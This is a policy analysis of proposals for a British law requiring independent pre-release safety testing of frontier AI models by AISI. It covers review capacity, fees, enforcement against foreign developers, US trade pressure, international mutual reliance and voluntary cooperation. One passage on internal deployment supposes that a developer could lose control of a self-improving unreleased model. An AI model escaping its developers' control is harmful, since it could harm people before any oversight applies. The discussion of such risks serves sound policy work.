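Twenty is also a guess. AISI tested more than 30 models in about its first two and a half years, or roughly 12 a year, and some of those tests came after release. GovAI's 375 releases over eight years average 47 a year from only four companies. If the law required a full review of each, the reviews would take 188 team-weeks a year and keep four teams busy 90% of the time. But most of those releases were not at the frontier, so the number of reviews depends heavily on how the law defines a frontier model and a new version.

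### Deadlines, fees and lighter reviews

A statutory time limit on reviews would let companies know the longest they could expect to wait, and would put pressure on an institution that might otherwise work slowly. Sexton worries about copying the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to act, and cites its recent approval of a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, seems to share the general concern. She told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that what keeps her up at night is how slowly governments move compared with the technology.

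But a deadline does not add testers. With two teams and a 30-day deadline, the September surge would have left two reviews about a week short of the time they needed, and the deadline for the last model would have passed before anyone started on it. The ministers who set the budget would bear none of the consequences, whether the law then allowed the launch or forbade it, so it would help if the reviewer had to publish how often it missed its deadline and why.

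A single deadline also suits few models well. Thirty days is too long for a small update and may be too short for a model whose biology scores have jumped. Most of Britain's merger reviews end after a short first stage, and only the difficult ones go on to a longer second stage. An AI reviewer might similarly have ten days to clear a model or give reasons for keeping it longer. Companies would know early whether they faced a serious delay, but a cautious reviewer could send too many models to the second stage.

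Lighter review of minor updates would save more time than any other remedy. Suppose 12 of the 20 submissions are updates needing one team-week each, and the other eight are new models needing four each. The workload would fall from 80 team-weeks to 44, and two teams would be busy only 42% of the time. The reviewer could fully review a few randomly chosen updates each year to discourage developers from presenting major changes as minor ones. Two such checks would add six team-weeks.

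Fees could pay for the teams. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, which are standard in many other regulated sectors. A fee of £1 million would be small next to the billions of dollars the Institute said companies were investing in more capable models, and less than half the sales lost in the earlier example of a ten-day delay.

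A reviewer funded by fees from five or six companies might become reluctant to upset them. Parliament can reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law and making it payable whatever the result, so that a company couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome decision. The government already accepts less formal support from companies it might regulate. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and either company could decline to renew its credits if it disliked a decision.

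Accredited private testers could help when many models arrive at once, since the reviewer would not have to employ them all year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and certifies AI systems, has created 12,500 jobs, and the government is supporting it with an £11 million innovation fund. But far fewer people than that can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them already work for AISI. Accreditation would add less capacity at first than the size of the industry suggests, and AISI could lose staff to the firms it was relying on. Sexton adds that private testers would find it harder to use classified information, so they would help least with weapons-related testing.

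Exempting small firms would also reduce the workload. The Tony Blair Institute wanted any initial law to cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems, partly because the government could not police everyone else. But an exemption based on size would miss a small company that retrained a powerful open-weight model for a dangerous purpose. A better rule would waive the fee for small firms and help them with the paperwork, but still test any model that showed dangerous abilities.

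### Would a review protect the largest companies?

Opponents of compulsion often argue that it entrenches large companies, because rules cost a small firm proportionately more. If a review cost a developer £3 million in fees, staff time and legal advice, that would be 0.015% of annual turnover for a company with £20 billion and 3% for one with £100 million. The smaller firm may also rely on investors' money, and a month's delay could matter more to it than the fee. Large companies would have staff who dealt with the reviewer every few weeks and knew what it required.

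A high threshold would remove much of this objection. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a review, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not need one. Labour's manifesto promised to regulate only a handful of companies, and Ritchie still thinks that is the right target.

The threshold has to stay high for this to work, so it should rise as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold would cover more small firms each year, and a law aimed at a handful of companies would slowly become the barrier its opponents describe. The added rule for models with dangerous abilities would still cover a few small developers, and the objection is fair in their case. They could reasonably ask for free reviews and a guaranteed place in the queue, so that a start-up with one model does not have to wait behind three from OpenAI.

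British businesses that use AI have a stronger complaint than those that might one day build a frontier model. As Smith notes, Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, so a review would hold back few domestic challengers. But thousands of British firms compete with American ones that would get each new model first. A software company in Leeds that gets a better coding model ten days after its rival in Boston would lose a little each time, and it would lose far more if a developer chose not to sell in Britain at all. Ritchie and colleagues warn that rules that are too strict and too broad could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without making the world much safer.

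## Whether Britain could enforce a duty on foreign developers

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that a testing law would make developers stop selling in Britain. He says it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and Reynolds argued that this limits how far British law can restrain them, according to Business Quarter. In Constantin's account, Reynolds described the AI race as largely a competition between the two great powers and said that no country could pass such a law alone. He added that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

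Reynolds was answering two proposals at once. He is largely right about the first, a law to slow the development of frontier AI, because a company in San Francisco can go on training models whatever Parliament decides. The second is a duty to let outsiders test a model before it goes on sale in Britain. A developer could meet that duty without slowing its research, so the location of the research matters much less.

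Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had sounded less confident in November, when it wrote that most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The two statements are compatible, because Britain can decide what a Californian company may sell in Britain even though it has no say over how that company trains a model in Texas. It already does this for cars, toys and medicines from abroad.

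### A duty attached to supply

A clearing-house law would probably apply to anyone who makes a covered model available to users in the UK. Drafters would have to define "makes available" carefully, because British customers can subscribe to a chatbot, connect their own software to a model on the developer's servers, rent the model through a cloud company or buy a British product that contains it. If the duty covered only direct sales, a developer could leave its British business to resellers, who have no version without safeguards to give testers. The developer should therefore carry the duty whenever it supplies the model to Britain or allows someone else to.

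*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises a discussion among experts in Oxford and was written when Labour's bill still looked likely. It suggests a broader test, which would cover any developer whose models might foreseeably do Britain serious harm. That could include a developer with no British customers if criminals were likely to use its model against British hospitals. Such a clause would be hard to enforce against a company that sells nothing in Britain, because the company would have little there to lose.

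British data protection law already applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. The best-known test case concerns Clearview AI, an American company that collected people's photographs from the internet for a face recognition service. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview had no establishment or customers in Britain, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*.

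In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview worked only for foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judgment confirms that the law covers any company that wants to monitor the behaviour of UK residents.

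That is encouraging for a clearing house, because frontier developers have much closer links with Britain than Clearview did. But the case is a poor example of enforcement. RPC's *Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand. Clearview has since won permission to appeal on jurisdiction, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*. The tribunals' two opposite rulings on jurisdiction came two years apart, and a frontier developer might replace its best model half a dozen times in that period.

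The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, stronger powers. It covers foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. American courts do not normally enforce another country's fines, so Ofcom has few ways to collect from an American company that keeps no money in Britain.

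The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving a non-compliant website, or internet providers to block it. Parliament could give an AI regulator similar powers. The regulator might rarely need them, because frontier developers earn money from banks, law firms and government departments, which would not knowingly buy from a supplier that was breaking the law.

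Blocking a model, however, would take it away from British customers, which is the loss Reynolds wants to avoid. Developers would know that the regulator was reluctant to use its heaviest sanction. Fines are a more believable threat, as long as the developer has offices, bank accounts or unpaid invoices in Britain from which a court could collect.

### London headquarters, sales offices and published weights

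Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, although Smith is right that Britain owns no general-purpose AI developer. British inspectors could visit its offices, demand documents and question its engineers. Parliament could also regulate what the company does in Britain with a model months before anyone buys it.

Even so, Britain would not control Gemini. Google can keep the model's weights in another country and decide in California who may use them. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June could stop British engineers in London from using a model they had helped to build. If British law were stricter about development than about sales, Google would also have a reason to move its most sensitive work to California. A duty that applies at the point of sale treats Gemini and its American rivals alike.

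A developer with only a sales office in London gives inspectors much less to examine, because its engineers, test results and weights are abroad. The regulator would have to rely on barring the company from launching in Britain until it has given testers access. The regulator wouldn't need the power to enter the company's buildings in California, because a company that wants to sell in Britain would have to come to the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have more than sales staff in London, but they make their most important decisions and keep their most important models in the United States.

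A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights may have no British office, revenue or customers. Anyone in Britain can download the model from an American website and run it. The Commons committee expects the low cost of such models to speed up their adoption, so that foreign systems could become embedded throughout the economy. Parliament could put a duty on the cloud companies that rent these models to British customers and on the firms that build products with them. This would cover much of the commercial use, but not a criminal running a private copy.

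Caputo and colleagues propose offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part. A Chinese developer that hoped to sell services to European banks might accept. One that publishes its models to win prestige or undercut American companies would have less use for a British certificate.

### Comply, delay, withdraw or ignore

A foreign developer has four possible responses to a British duty. It can comply in time for its planned launch, launch in Britain later than elsewhere, block British users or ignore the law. It has a financial reason to stay and comply if:

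expected UK profit > cost of compliance + expected cost of other countries copying the rule

The last term matters because the British rule might be cheap to comply with, while 20 versions of it would not be. A developer may therefore resist a small country's law to discourage larger countries from copying it.

Suppose a developer makes £200 million a year in profit from British customers, and complying would cost it £30 million a year in fees, staff and delayed sales. If other countries copied the rule, the developer would lose another £400 million a year. It thinks complying in Britain makes this 25 percentage points more likely, which adds an expected cost of £100 million a year. If it ignores the law, it risks a fine of £800 million, or 4% of its £20 billion worldwide turnover. The table is based on an assumed one-in-four chance each year that Britain collects the fine.

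| Response | Calculation (£ million a year) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 200 − 30 − 100 | 70 |
| Block British users | No British sales or costs | 0 |
| Ignore the law | 200 − (0.25 × 800) | 0 |

Complying is the best choice here, but that depends on the guesses. The developer should leave if complying would raise the chance of copying by more than 42.5 percentage points. At 50 points, the expected cost of copying would be £200 million, and the developer would lose £30 million a year by staying. If Britain's chance of collecting the fine fell below about 16%, ignoring the law would pay better than complying.

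The effect of other countries copying Britain's duty is the hardest term to estimate, and developers have a reason to exaggerate it. Withdrawing from Britain would not necessarily stop other countries from regulating. The EU already has rules for these models, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. Companies can also threaten to leave without committing to it, so ministers should not take a threat as proof that a company would go.

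Developers are more likely to delay releasing models in Britain than to withdraw from it. If Britain provides a thirtieth of a developer's sales, holding a model back everywhere for ten days costs about 30 times as much as holding it back in Britain alone. A company that had not finished its British review by launch day would normally launch elsewhere on time and make British customers wait. Reynolds's warning about losing access is therefore more convincing if it means Britain would get models late than if it means Britain would never get them.

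Companies' behaviour under other laws mostly fits this. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data. The developers that signed the EU's code of practice also kept selling there, though the EU is a much larger market than Britain.

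When Canada required large platforms to pay publishers for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year and kept its news links. Both companies stayed in Canada, but Meta dropped the part of its service that the law had made expensive. An AI developer could similarly sell Britain its ordinary models but withhold its most capable one, which British cyber defenders would want most.

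In February 2025, after reports that the Home Office had secretly demanded access to encrypted data, Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for stored files, but it went on selling iPhones in Britain. American officials took up the dispute, and that August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Washington's intervention, rather than the loss of one feature, appears to have changed the government's mind.

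### Trade pressure from Washington

A trade dispute can make a British law expensive even if every developer would comply with it. Tariffs could fall on carmakers or whisky distillers that have nothing to do with AI, so ministers have to consider costs that a developer would leave out when deciding whether to comply.

Since 2025, Britain and the United States have been trying to complete a Tech Prosperity Deal, which began as an informal memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how the deal fell through almost immediately in disputes over farm products, online safety and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the two sides have not agreed on the tax or the online safety rules. The US government has also threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital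 taxes.

The Digital Services Tax shows how Washington might treat a frontier AI law. Britain takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax covers only companies that earn more than £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain. Those thresholds apply regardless of nationality, but the first Trump administration argued that the tax discriminated against American firms such as Google and Amazon. The second Trump administration has said it will respond to discriminatory taxes and regulations with tariffs. A compute threshold for AI models would also apply to companies of any nationality, but most of the companies selling models above it in Britain would be American.

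But the tax, in force since 2020, has survived years of American pressure. Starmer's government nearly cut it in exchange for lower tariffs but kept it. In August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, and Politico reported that the government would replace it only once a global solution was in place. Google and Amazon have kept doing business in Britain throughout. A testing law might face stronger pressure, because the White House has treated frontier models as a matter of national security as well as trade.

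Having no frontier AI law has not earned Britain much goodwill either. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, and Kirkwood reports that pledges linked to it have since been abandoned. The White House also had AISI shut out of new models for a time in September. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on American companies and now, officials suspect, on the US government. Dacombe wants Britain to make more of its soft power. That may well do Britain less harm than confrontation, but Britain was already relying on soft power when it lost access.

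Ministers could defend the British duty more easily if it resembled something the United States already did. American officials could not easily call a 30-day review discriminatory while asking their own companies for up to 30 days. The original memorandum included plans to align AI policy and develop standards together, so a revived deal could settle how the two countries share tests. But Kirkwood warns that Britain might trade away its powers to regulate technology in return for closer ties.

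### Harms that a condition of sale cannot reach

Even if every developer complied, the law would not cover some of the most serious risks. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. An attacker abroad does not need a model that is on sale in Britain, and some people in Britain would get round any block with a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

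A duty would be even harder to enforce on internal deployment. Burnham told the same hearing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months. A company in California could use an unreleased model in this way for a year without supplying anything to Britain. If the company lost control of the model, the harm could reach Britain before any British duty applied.

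Parliament could extend the condition of sale to cover some of this. Britain's medicines regulator inspects foreign factories that supply British patients, so there is precedent for asking how a product was made. A developer wanting to sell its next model in Britain might have to report how it had used earlier versions internally, what incidents had occurred and how it had contained them. Britain could refuse the sale if the developer would not answer.

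That would work only on companies that wanted to sell, and usually after the event. It would also make developers less willing to comply, perhaps much less, because they guard this information more closely than almost anything else. A company might hand over a finished model for testing but give up British sales rather than have its research inspected. Britain would need the US government's help to prevent a dangerous experiment in California.

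### Relying on another country's review

Caputo and colleagues propose a law that would cover foreign developers but let the British authorities rely, where possible, on credible assurances from regulators abroad. Britain would keep a power to act directly in an emergency. This mutual reliance would need several countries to take part, because no single state can create a system of reviewers who trust one another.

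In practice, an American developer might submit its model to CAISI, the American testing centre, and send the results to AISI in London. AISI would check which risks the tests had covered, which version of the model CAISI had tested and how much access its testers had. If the review was good enough, Britain would accept it. If the review covered hacking but not biological weapons, AISI would test only for biological weapons. The developer would avoid a second full review, and AISI could spend its time on models that nobody else had examined.

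Mutual reliance would also give developers less reason to resist a British duty. If other countries copied Britain's law, this would be expensive for a company mainly because each country might demand its own tests. If ten countries accepted one review, the company in the earlier example would have much less to fear from the law spreading. The Oxford experts hope for a "London Effect", in which Britain's rules influence what companies do elsewhere. Developers may see that as a reason to resist the first British law, and mutual reliance is the best way to reassure them.

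But Britain currently has few foreign reviews to rely on. The American framework is voluntary and unpublished, and the EU's AI Office receives developers' safety reports but does not have to approve them. A British regulator could use these reports as evidence, but it could not treat a company's own report as another government's assurance.

Relying on American tests would also mean trusting the testers when their priorities differ from Britain's. They might conclude that a model was safe enough for the United States without considering software that only the National Health Service uses. They might also find a serious weakness and keep it secret so that American agencies could exploit it or secure American systems first. That was the White House's reason for holding models back from AISI in September. A British law would therefore need to include a right to see the evidence behind a foreign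 assurance, and a deadline after which AISI could run its own tests.

If British officials learned of a dangerous flaw that the foreign reviewer had missed, they could use the emergency power to order the developer to suspend the model in Britain or restrict the feature responsible. That would protect people from faults in products they use themselves, such as an agent that deletes a hospital's records. It would do little against attackers outside Britain, and it would come too late if the model's weights had already been published. But a company would probably find a rarely used emergency power easier to accept than a British review of every launch.

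### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to get other governments to act together. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027, and he has promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. The result would be called the Manchester Compact. He described his four principles, which include independent verification, as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". Leading developers, including Anthropic, had taken part in his private discussions, and he told MPs that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

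An agreement would answer Reynolds's objection if it covered the right countries. A developer could not punish Britain for a rule that also applied in the United States, Japan and India. It would also gain nothing by resisting the rule to discourage other countries from copying it, because they would already have adopted it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China.

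Those two governments have the most to lose from a binding agreement, and either could block one because the G20 works by consensus. Its declarations are also political promises that no court can enforce. If governments agreed only that developers should allow independent verification, the compact would resemble the Seoul commitments with governments' signatures added. To change what happens before a launch, governments would have to promise that developers in their countries would submit models for review, that reviewers would share results, and that no government would stop a company from giving a model to another member's testers.

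The last promise might be the most valuable to Britain and the hardest to get from Washington. A compromise could let American agencies go first but guarantee AISI a fixed number of days before launch. China's agreement would matter most for open-weight models. If Chinese companies kept publishing weights without review, a compact among everyone else would leave British attackers and defenders with the same free models as before.

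Britain would also have to decide what to do during negotiations. The Commons committee has started collecting evidence on a global convention in 2027, but recommends domestic measures in the meantime. Burnham has kept the option of acting before the talks finish. A short British law with a delayed start could show other governments that he was serious, and mutual reliance could let Britain drop its own tests once an international review existed. The risk is that the US government would respond to the law before agreeing to the compact.

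If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could try a smaller group. *Locked in*, from the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control an essential part of the AI supply chain on its own. It recommends managing dependence on American models together with other middle powers that can pool substantial capabilities. A clearing house would benefit most from pooling customers and testers. If the partners' markets added four times Britain's sales, the developer in the earlier example would risk £1 billion of annual profit by walking away, instead of £200 million. Its testing costs need not rise much if the countries shared one review. The group still could not force an American company to hand over a model against Washington's orders.

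## What a legal duty would do to voluntary cooperation

Whatever other countries agree to, AISI will still depend on developers for help that a law cannot easily compel, such as a candid talk with an engineer or an early look at a model in training. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. The likelihood of that depends on what the law requires and what it leaves voluntary.

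### Three ways to combine law and agreement

Parliament could make companies' existing commitments binding. It could keep testing voluntary but create a power to require it of companies that refuse. Or it could set a legal minimum and leave deeper work to voluntary agreement.

| Arrangement | A company that already cooperates | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Does much the same work, but risks a penalty for breaking its promises | Must assess risks and follow a safety framework; need not give AISI a model unless the law adds that duty |
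| Reserve power | Carries on as before | Receives an order to hand over the model |
| Legal minimum | Must provide part of what it now gives freely, and decides whether to go on giving the rest | Must provide the minimum for every covered model |

Ritchie wants Parliament to enforce the Seoul commitments. But in these, companies agreed only to consider the results of outside testing, so even if Parliament had made them binding word for word, Anthropic could still have launched Mythos 5.1 without involving AISI. Ritchie also wants compulsory testing before release. The companies never agreed to this, so Parliament would have to add the duty itself, and it would be the most important clause in the law.

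In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute advised the government not to limit itself by copying existing commitments into an Act. Some of these commitments translate badly into legal duties, and many developers have signed several different sets. Enforcement can also penalise the companies that promised most. A company with a strict safety framework could be fined for missing a target that its rival never set, which would give it a reason to weaken the framework. Companies would also be more cautious about signing future declarations.

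When ministers were planning a bill, Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* that the government might continue to rely on agreements with developers even after giving the testing body a statutory footing. Under a reserve power, AISI would ask for models as it does now, but ministers could order a company to submit one if it refused or offered terms that made testing pointless. The Tony Blair Institute thought the government would need some powers like this, even if it expected to use them rarely. Until a regulator existed, ministers could impose the penalties, using evidence from AISI.

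A reserve power cannot secure a review before launch if ministers learn of a refusal on launch day. If an order takes a week and a review takes four, AISI needs to know about the model at least five weeks before launch, so even a reserve power requires a duty to notify. Ministers must also be willing to use the power. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the Mythos 5.1 decision caused concern inside Whitehall and AISI. In public, the Cabinet Office spoke only of close collaboration. A company that saw this response might reasonably expect ministers not to issue an order.

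With a legal minimum, nobody would have to decide whether to confront a particular company. For each covered model, a developer might have to give notice, share its own test results and provide 20 working days of access to a version without safeguards. Access during training and joint work on repairs would stay voluntary, but companies have their own reasons to continue with both. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and says their feedback helps against some of the most sophisticated attempts at misuse.

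A legal duty could lead companies to give AISI only what the law requires. Twenty days would be a large improvement on the four that AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but AISI could still end up worse off if OpenAI's lawyers then stopped the company's engineers from discussing anything the law did not list. This risk does not arise with a company that currently gives AISI nothing.

### Why companies might share less

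Economists say that a rule "crowds out" cooperation when people stop doing willingly what they now have to do. GovAI's information-sharing proposal, which predates AISI, recommended a voluntary scheme partly because compulsory or repeated requests might reduce the amount and quality of the information companies share. It also warned against discouraging companies from running tests that might reveal risks. Avoiding these tests would be worse than withholding the results, because neither the company nor the regulator would learn about any risks they might have revealed.

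Companies also cooperate to gain a good reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. A legal duty would remove the credit for basic testing, since every company would have to do it, but companies could still compete by doing more than the law required.

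How much crowding out matters depends on how many models AISI would miss without a law. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, each with one serious flaw. AISI gets 18 models by agreement and finds 60% of the flaws in those 18, or about 11. If a law gave AISI all 20 models but made companies so guarded that AISI found only half the flaws, it would find 10, slightly fewer than under the voluntary arrangement. The law would do better only if AISI found more than 54% of the flaws. If AISI got only 12 models by agreement, that threshold would fall to 36%.

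In these invented numbers, every flaw is equally dangerous. The models AISI misses may well matter more than the average, since Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. The objection to a law was therefore stronger in August, when AISI was getting almost every Western frontier model, than a month later. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI. Britain had no AI regulator at the time, so fear of one could not have driven Anthropic away.

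Companies can withhold cooperation for legal reasons under a voluntary system too. Ritchie points out that a warning from AISI about a new risk could expose a company to negligence claims. As models get more dangerous, such warnings will become more common and more serious, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to ask for AISI's opinion. He fears that voluntary testing will fail when Britain needs it most.

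### Protecting candour without protecting bad conduct

Ritchie takes crowding out seriously, but thinks it is a reason to separate AISI from the regulator and strictly limit the information they share. He says companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a similar division, in which AISI would monitor and publicly report whether companies complied but leave enforcement to others. Its example was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health and care data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

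The two proposals differ on how much information AISI should pass on. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to share relevant information with other regulators for defined purposes, partly so that those regulators could hold companies to their safety commitments. A company that read this might see little separation between researchers and enforcers. But complete separation would be absurd in an emergency, because AISI could know that a model helps novices make a biological weapon and be unable to tell the body that could stop its release.

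A workable rule would list the few findings that AISI must report to the regulator, such as a severe danger that the developer has not fixed before launch. Everything else would stay with the researchers. Engineers would then know in advance which conversations could reach the regulator. They might still avoid discussing reportable subjects, so the legal minimum should cover those subjects.

Protection from liability is harder to get right. GovAI suggested that assurances on liability might encourage companies to keep looking for risks. If the assurance went too far, a company could report a flaw to AISI, launch anyway and escape responsibility for the damage. Parliament could instead stop the regulator from using a voluntary disclosure as evidence against the company that made it, but let the regulator act on the same facts if it found them another way. Companies would then have less reason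 to hide flaws, and would still be responsible for the damage if they launched without fixing them.

Confidentiality rules can reassure a company's lawyers, but they would not help if the threat to AISI's access came from the US government.

Supporters of a duty also argue that companies that cooperate today bear costs that their rivals avoid by refusing, and that a duty would end this advantage. The government could achieve part of this without a general duty by buying only models that have undergone an independent evaluation. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes something similar for American federal agencies, which would stop using frontier systems that had not had a recognised safety evaluation. The Tony Blair Institute listed restrictions on government contracts among the possible penalties. Such restrictions would matter most to companies that want to sell to the health service or the armed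 forces, and hardly at all to a company that gives its models away.

### Lessons from aviation and company takeovers

In the 1970s, American aviation officials had to deal with pilots' fear of confiding in a regulator. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

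NASA removes names from pilots' safety reports before it shares the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. This is good evidence for separating researchers from enforcers. It is also evidence that people will still volunteer information when they have legal duties, because the same pilots work under licences, inspections and a duty to report accidents.

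Denmark's experience is even more relevant, because Denmark made the reporting itself compulsory. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report safety incidents, with possible penalties for failing to do so, but kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Many of the extra reports may have been trivial, and since the duty and the protection were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. But the increase is hard to reconcile with a general claim that compulsion makes people share less.

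NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a regulator could probably guess which of five AI companies had built a model with a particular flaw. A tired pilot is also easier to forgive than a company that knew about a danger and launched its model anyway. Confidential reporting would probably suit near misses and early research findings better than safety evidence for a planned release.

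The UK Takeover Panel, which sets and enforces the rules for buying public companies, is a closer precedent for putting a voluntary system into law. City institutions created it in 1968 without statutory powers. Bankers followed its rulings largely because other firms might refuse to deal with anyone who didn't. After an EU directive required a legal framework, the Companies Act 2006 gave the Panel the power to demand documents and ask a court to enforce its rulings.

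The 2006 Act mostly did not slow the Panel or lead bidders to sue each other for tactical advantage, though many in the City had feared that a statute would do both. Judges had already said in 1987 that they would be reluctant to interfere during a bid, and the Act restricted lawsuits over breaches of the rules. Companies still consult the Panel's staff in confidence before they act. The Panel first asked a court to enforce a ruling in 2017, when it pursued the businessman Dave King for failing to make a required offer for shares in the parent company of Rangers football club.

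The Takeover Panel shows that a body can gain legal powers, use them rarely and go on giving informal advice. It is also slight evidence against Ritchie's strict separation of advice from enforcement, since it does both. But the Panel had almost 40 years of authority before it got its legal powers, while AISI has had three. Bankers who advise on British takeovers also need to keep working in London, whereas a frontier developer can launch in other countries first and decide about Britain later.

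Ritchie argues that financial services solved the problem of candour decades ago, though he doesn't explain how. One example is the rule that financial firms must be open with their regulator and disclose anything it would reasonably expect to know. A similar duty for AI developers would make it riskier for their lawyers to disclose only a fixed list of documents. It would still be hard to prove that a company in California had withheld information without a whistleblower.

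### What developers say they would accept

In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether safety testing before release should be legally mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had published proposals in June that would require such testing by law, but both companies wrote mainly for the United States.

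On 30 November, Amodei went further and called for a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block public releases and internal use through a defined process that prevented arbitrary decisions. He argued that even if most companies behave safely, a single one that doesn't can endanger the public, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

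*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei's call for regulation as a request to the American federal government and reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. His request does not make him a supporter of a British veto. Still, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) invites other countries to adapt its recommendations to their own "capacity and authority". On its policy page, Anthropic also supports model testing by governments with the technical capacity to do it, and names AISI as one of the two government bodies to which it already submitted models.

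Anthropic's framework supports, in principle, testing by a body like AISI, and it leaves room for a British duty. But ministers cannot tell from it what Anthropic would do if British law required a test and the White House objected. The company's conduct with Mythos 5.1, less than three months after it published the framework, suggests that it would put Washington's wishes first.

OpenAI would have CAISI run the compulsory review, without a power to block releases, and its blueprint mentions AISI only as a partner. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Its paper *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* complains that a patchwork of state laws will not produce a coherent system, so the company is unlikely to welcome a separate set of rules from Britain. Anthropic is more tolerant, since it would let states keep their own laws unless Congress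 passed one at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI's blueprint could still help AISI. Under it, developers would remain free to share models with trusted outside testers before or alongside CAISI's review. If Congress wrote that into law, the White House would find it harder to ask companies to make AISI wait. OpenAI also wants democratic countries to develop compatible safety frameworks, so it might accept a British legal duty that relied on American test results. Britain would have more trouble getting it to accept a second full review.

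### Using company frameworks as evidence

A British regulator could accept developers' safety frameworks as evidence while applying its own standard.

Suppose the regulator requires a model's safeguards to withstand 60 hours of attack by experts. One company's framework requires 100 hours, and its safeguards last 120. Another company's framework requires only 20, and its safeguards last 30. Both companies have met their own frameworks, but only the first company's model meets the British standard. The regulator would use both companies' test results but set the safety threshold itself.

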